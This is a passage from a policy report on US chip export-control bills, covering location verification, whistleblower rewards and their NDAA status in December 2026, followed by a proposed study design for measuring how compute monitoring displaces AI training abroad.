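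The equipment looks cheap compared with the value of the chips in the Supermicro case. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the software update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

Nvidia and its industry group object mainly for commercial reasons. Foreign customers may distrust chips that report their location to a system required by the US government, and some could buy from Huawei instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him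 privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account also covers only whether tracking is possible, not whether it would reduce Nvidia's sales.

The bill might not lead to electronic tracking. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice so that nobody can prepare. The Chilean results support this, since regular inspections there were about a third as effective as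 unpredictable ones. The March version also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, twice as long as the 2025 version.

Location verification, like a registry, would help against smuggling but not against offshore rental, which is why the Remote Access Security Act takes a different approach. Location verification also can't show whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one.

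### Rewards for whistleblowers

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give people who supply original information about illegal chip exports 10 to 30% of the fines the government collects as a result, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). BIS would run a secure reporting site, open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The scheme is modelled on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and fines would cover its costs.

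In the Supermicro case, a civil penalty of just over $1 billion would bring a whistleblower between $102 million and $306 million. Large operations would be more likely to be reported than small ones because more people know about them. If each person who knows about a diversion has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64% with 20 people and 14% with three.

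Rewards address displacement across borders better than inspections do, because an employee in Singapore can report on a site that an American inspector has no right to enter. They could also help enforce the November 2026 rule on supplying foreign data centres, which is part of the same export controls. However, the reward depends on the government collecting a fine, and a front company that has closed has no money to pay one. Host governments may dislike a foreign agency paying their residents for information, and employees in China could face serious risks that an American promise of confidentiality can't remove.

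The bill passed the Senate unanimously in May 2026, so it has drawn much less opposition than chip tracking. It applies only to export controls, and SB 53 offers no such rewards to employees who report problems with AI training.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress is close to passing some of these measures in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*). House and Senate leaders then agreed to add three chip export bills to the final package. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add them on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

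The main bill is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act was one of the three under consideration in November, so it is probably in the package. As of 5 December, Congress had not published the final text or voted on it, and the details of the location requirement could still change. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act went to the House as a separate bill and apparently has not become law.

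The chip measures still face opposition in the United States and abroad. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for leaving them out of the bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. China's government has called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

None of these bills would require anyone to report a training run. Shared provider records and a general chip registry remain proposals.

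### A study that could measure compute displacement

Compulsory reporting of training runs doesn't exist yet, so researchers still have time to collect data before it starts. Suppose a group of countries required cloud providers to report large runs, and fined developers that ignored their safety duties. A study of displacement would compare three areas. The treated area would be the monitored countries. The catchment area would be the places the runs were likely to move to, which researchers would choose in advance by looking for spare chips, available power and providers that already serve the affected developers. The control area would be countries with AI data centres that those developers couldn't easily use, for example because other customers had reserved the capacity for years.

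No country is completely cut off from the world market, so some displaced work could move to the control countries too. That would inflate the estimate of normal growth and cause the study to underestimate displacement.

A government could get stronger evidence by applying the rule to randomly chosen providers first, but fewer than ten providers may be able to host frontier training. With six providers, there are only 20 ways to choose three, so even the most extreme result would arise by chance one time in 20. Randomly choosing which data centres get surprise audits would give many more units to compare, but it would test only for movement between sites within a country, not for movement abroad.

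The baseline should cover at least a year, since large runs are rare and take months. It should also end before the government announces the rule. Bank depositors moved their money between the signing of a treaty and its entry into force, so a baseline that included those months would have hidden part of their response.

Researchers would then need several outcomes, because each has a different weakness:

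- **Chip sales and imports** show where capacity is growing but miss smuggled chips and say nothing about who rents the rest.
- **Power use** shows that a site is busy. Satellite images of cooling equipment give only its maximum capacity, and a meter on site is needed to tell training from other work.
- **Rental prices** respond quickly, although long contracts at private prices don't affect them straight away.
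- **Declared training sites** link a model to a place, but a developer that moved to avoid monitoring has a reason not to declare the new one.

At least one measure has to be independent of the rule, as the satellite data were in the studies of forests and air pollution.

In an invented example, the monitored countries have 100 units of computing capacity devoted to large runs before the rule, the likely destinations have 40 and the control countries have 60. Two years later, the control countries have 120. Without the rule, the monitored countries and likely destinations should also have doubled, to 200 and 80.

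| Result | Monitored countries | Likely destinations | Displacement quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 150 | 95 | −0.3 |
| Diffusion | 150 | 70 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 150 | 80 | 0 |
| Rule had no effect | 200 | 95 | Undefined |

In the top row, the monitored countries have 50 units fewer than expected and the likely destinations have 15 more, so movement abroad cancelled 30% of the reduction. Capacity grew in every group of countries, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the rule look ineffective. In the bottom row, the likely destinations grew just as much, but that growth can't be displacement because the monitored countries have no shortfall.

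Rental prices help to show why capacity grew. If developers move to a country, both the amount of computing in use there and its rental price should rise relative to the control countries. If the amount rises while the price falls, new data centres are a more likely explanation than displaced demand. Price data would have been useful in Malaysia, where trade figures alone couldn't separate the two explanations.

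A quotient near zero would count as "neither" only if the margin of error were narrow. The researchers might decide in advance that the margin must rule out displacement of more than a quarter of the reduction, and call any less precise result inconclusive. This standard would be hard to meet when a few contracts dominate the totals. If each unit in the table were 1,000 H100-equivalents, one rental the size of Tencent's in Japan would be more than twice the 15-unit increase.

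Following individual developers would make the totals easier to interpret by separating displacement from replacement by foreign rivals and from runs that moved abroad but still met their legal duties. Confidential interviews could identify changes of method, such as relying on distillation or keeping models just below the threshold, as they did for street prostitution in Jersey City. Researchers could also use mystery shoppers, as in Chile, to ask providers in each group of countries for a quote on a large block of chips and record which providers ask who the customer is.
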